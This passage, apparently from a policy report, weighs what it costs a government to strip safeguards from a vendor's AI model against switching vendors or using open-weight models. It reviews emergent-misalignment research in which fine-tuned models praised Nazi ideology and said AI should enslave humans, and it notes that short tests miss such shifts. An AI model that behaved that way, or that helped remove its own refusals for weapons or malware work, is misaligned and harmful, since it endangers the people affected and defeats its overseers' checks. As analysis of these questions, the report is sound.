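Salaries would usually cost the customer more than computing. Suppose five engineers, each costing $300,000 a year, spend half a year on the project, for a total of $750,000. If they also make 360 runs at $137 each, matching the number Hossain and colleagues made on each small model, computing adds about $49,000. The combined cost of roughly $800,000 is 0.4% of the $200 million that Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon could have been worth.

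Removing refusals alone should cost much less than this, but adding missing expertise could cost much more because expert work is expensive. Even the WMDP test's multiple-choice questions cost more than $200,000. A laboratory that wanted to restore weapons knowledge would have to collect and clean its own documents, then have scientists with the right clearances check the model's answers. Those scientists are scarce, and grading a model would take time from their own research.

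The customer also has to test the altered model together with everything connected to it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from an American defence consultancy, argues that the danger of an AI system in cyber operations depends on the model, its tools, the software that directs it and how independently it works. A state could use good tools to make up for a mediocre model. By the same reasoning, tools that the state's engineers had tuned to the original model could work less well after a small change to it.

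A vendor would struggle to sue a government, so legal exposure is probably a bigger worry for the government's contractors. A company that altered the weights for an agency might lose its licence for all its other work. A leak could also hurt the agency, since it might reveal a programme the agency had denied or give a rival state a copy of the model that no longer refuses anything. Other vendors might then sell that government only sealed machines.

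### Misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training

A customer that trains a model for one harmful task can find that it behaves badly at unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026, extending work first published in February 2025). The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also praised Nazi ideology and declared that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code.

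After GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write insecure code, it gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It would be a serious problem for a ministry, which might train a model to write malware and find that it also gave its operators bad advice.

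The comparison models are more important for estimating the side effects a state would face if it removed the restrictions. Betley and colleagues trained some models simply to comply with harmful requests, and these didn't show the same broad misbehaviour. Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had openly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The broad misbehaviour seems to depend on whether the training examples portray an assistant that secretly harms the person it is working for.

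A state therefore probably avoids this problem if it only wants to remove refusals, or if it trains a model on attack code labeled as attack code, as it naturally would. The effect of training on propaganda is harder to predict, because the model would be learning to deceive readers on the user's behalf.

Later work suggests that the effect varies enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause it and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They calculated each change as

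Δ = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, Δ would be 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The table shows the average Δ for each model, and the changes in its scores on three ability tests and in the share of its answers that made sense.

| Model | Average Δ | Ability (percentage points) | Coherent answers (percentage points) |
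|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The two newest models, at the bottom, changed least, but that may be luck. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their adapters reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, so a customer that retrained the whole model could change it more. The new Gemma model's average is low, but its deception score rose sharply, with a Δ of 0.425. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run might change some of these figures.

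An agency that checks a fine-tuned model with only a short test could miss the damage. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most earlier studies had used, but their answers to a larger test of 3,202 items showed a shift towards discrimination.

A skilled team may be able to prevent this misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a small set of directions already present in a model's activations before fine-tuning. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Editing the weights afterwards didn't remove the tendency, so a customer that discovered the problem late would have to repeat the training.

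### How good the alternatives are

These costs matter only if the customer wants this particular model. The Pentagon found it could do without Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other vendors by September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, claimed that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, though he had a strong incentive to describe the change as a success.

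An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was less impressed with the government's systems in general. Using Claude at home, this official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours at work. The official attributed the difference mainly to features missing from the department's unclassified platform, such as agents and access for other software. If so, how an agency sets up a model may affect its work more than which leading vendor it chooses.

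A government that can't get acceptable terms from any closed vendor can download an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares such models with the best publicly available closed ones on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

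The gap therefore depends on which government is choosing. A Chinese ministry can use Kimi without hesitation, while the Pentagon would probably insist on something like Ergo and accept a lag of about six months. A European ministry that didn't want to depend on China or the United States could consider Large 4, from the French company Mistral.

Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but it also cites the research group Epoch AI's average of about four months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. All these comparisons leave out models that the closed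 companies have built but not released.

A lag of a few months hardly matters for summarising intercepts or writing posts, because much older models could already do both, but it can matter a great deal in offensive cyber work. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found a wider gap in cyber than Raschka found for Kimi overall. AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

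AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows what such a gap can mean in practice. Kimi matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security, but neither model completed AISI's hardest network. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, which AISI had described days earlier as its hardest yet, in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. An intelligence agency that wants the best available model for cyberattacks therefore has a reason to accept a closed vendor's terms or try to get round them.

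### Updates as leverage

A vendor that can't switch off a delivered copy can still refuse to supply the next one, and at the present pace of progress the delivered copy soon becomes outdated. Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because its supplier might have fallen behind. A department that worries about this would not want to be stuck with an old version of Claude.

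But open-weight models limit how much a refusal can hurt. Suppose an agency had obtained a readable copy of Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026, and Anthropic had then cut the agency off. By 4 November, 64 days later, the agency could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude's September score on Raschka's index. If the agency would use only American models, its copy of Claude would still have been ahead of Ergo in December.

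A customer that loses updates therefore stays a few months behind the best closed models, as long as companies keep publishing strong weights. If they stopped, the customer would fall further behind every year, and a vendor's threat to withhold the next version would become much more powerful.

A customer that stays on good terms with the vendor also gets help when the model fails at a task, and new versions that the vendor has already tested. A customer that alters its own copy has to diagnose every fault itself, without knowing whether the fault came from the vendor's training or its own. If the vendor hasn't noticed the tampering and keeps supplying new versions, the customer must remove the safeguards and test the result again each time. At $800,000 each time, four new versions a year would cost $3.2 million, although the engineers would presumably get faster.

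### The most a safeguard can cost the customer

A customer that wants to do forbidden work will compare the money and effort needed for tampering with those needed for its other options, such as negotiating an exception, changing vendors or using an open-weight model. It will normally choose the option that takes the least, so the safeguard can't burden it more than that option would.

Suppose that removing a safeguard costs a customer $800,000 and switching vendors costs $20 million. The customer removes the safeguard. If the vendor spends heavily on tamper resistance and raises the cost of removal to $100 million, the customer switches vendors instead and pays $20 million. The extra resistance has some effect, but whatever the vendor spent to raise the cost of removal above $20 million was wasted on this customer.

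The cost ceiling is lowest for surveillance and propaganda, because many models are good enough, and highest for cyber work that even the best closed models can barely do. The ceiling for biological weapons is harder to estimate. Another company's model may have similar gaps in its knowledge, but a state could also use its own scientists, which may be cheaper if it already has a weapons laboratory.

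Raising this ceiling much would take several vendors keeping the same bans. The Pentagon was able to replace Claude with other closed models because their developers accepted terms that Anthropic had refused. If all of them had insisted on Anthropic's two bans, the department's best American alternative would have been an open-weight model about six months behind. That model would still have been good enough to sort Americans' location records.
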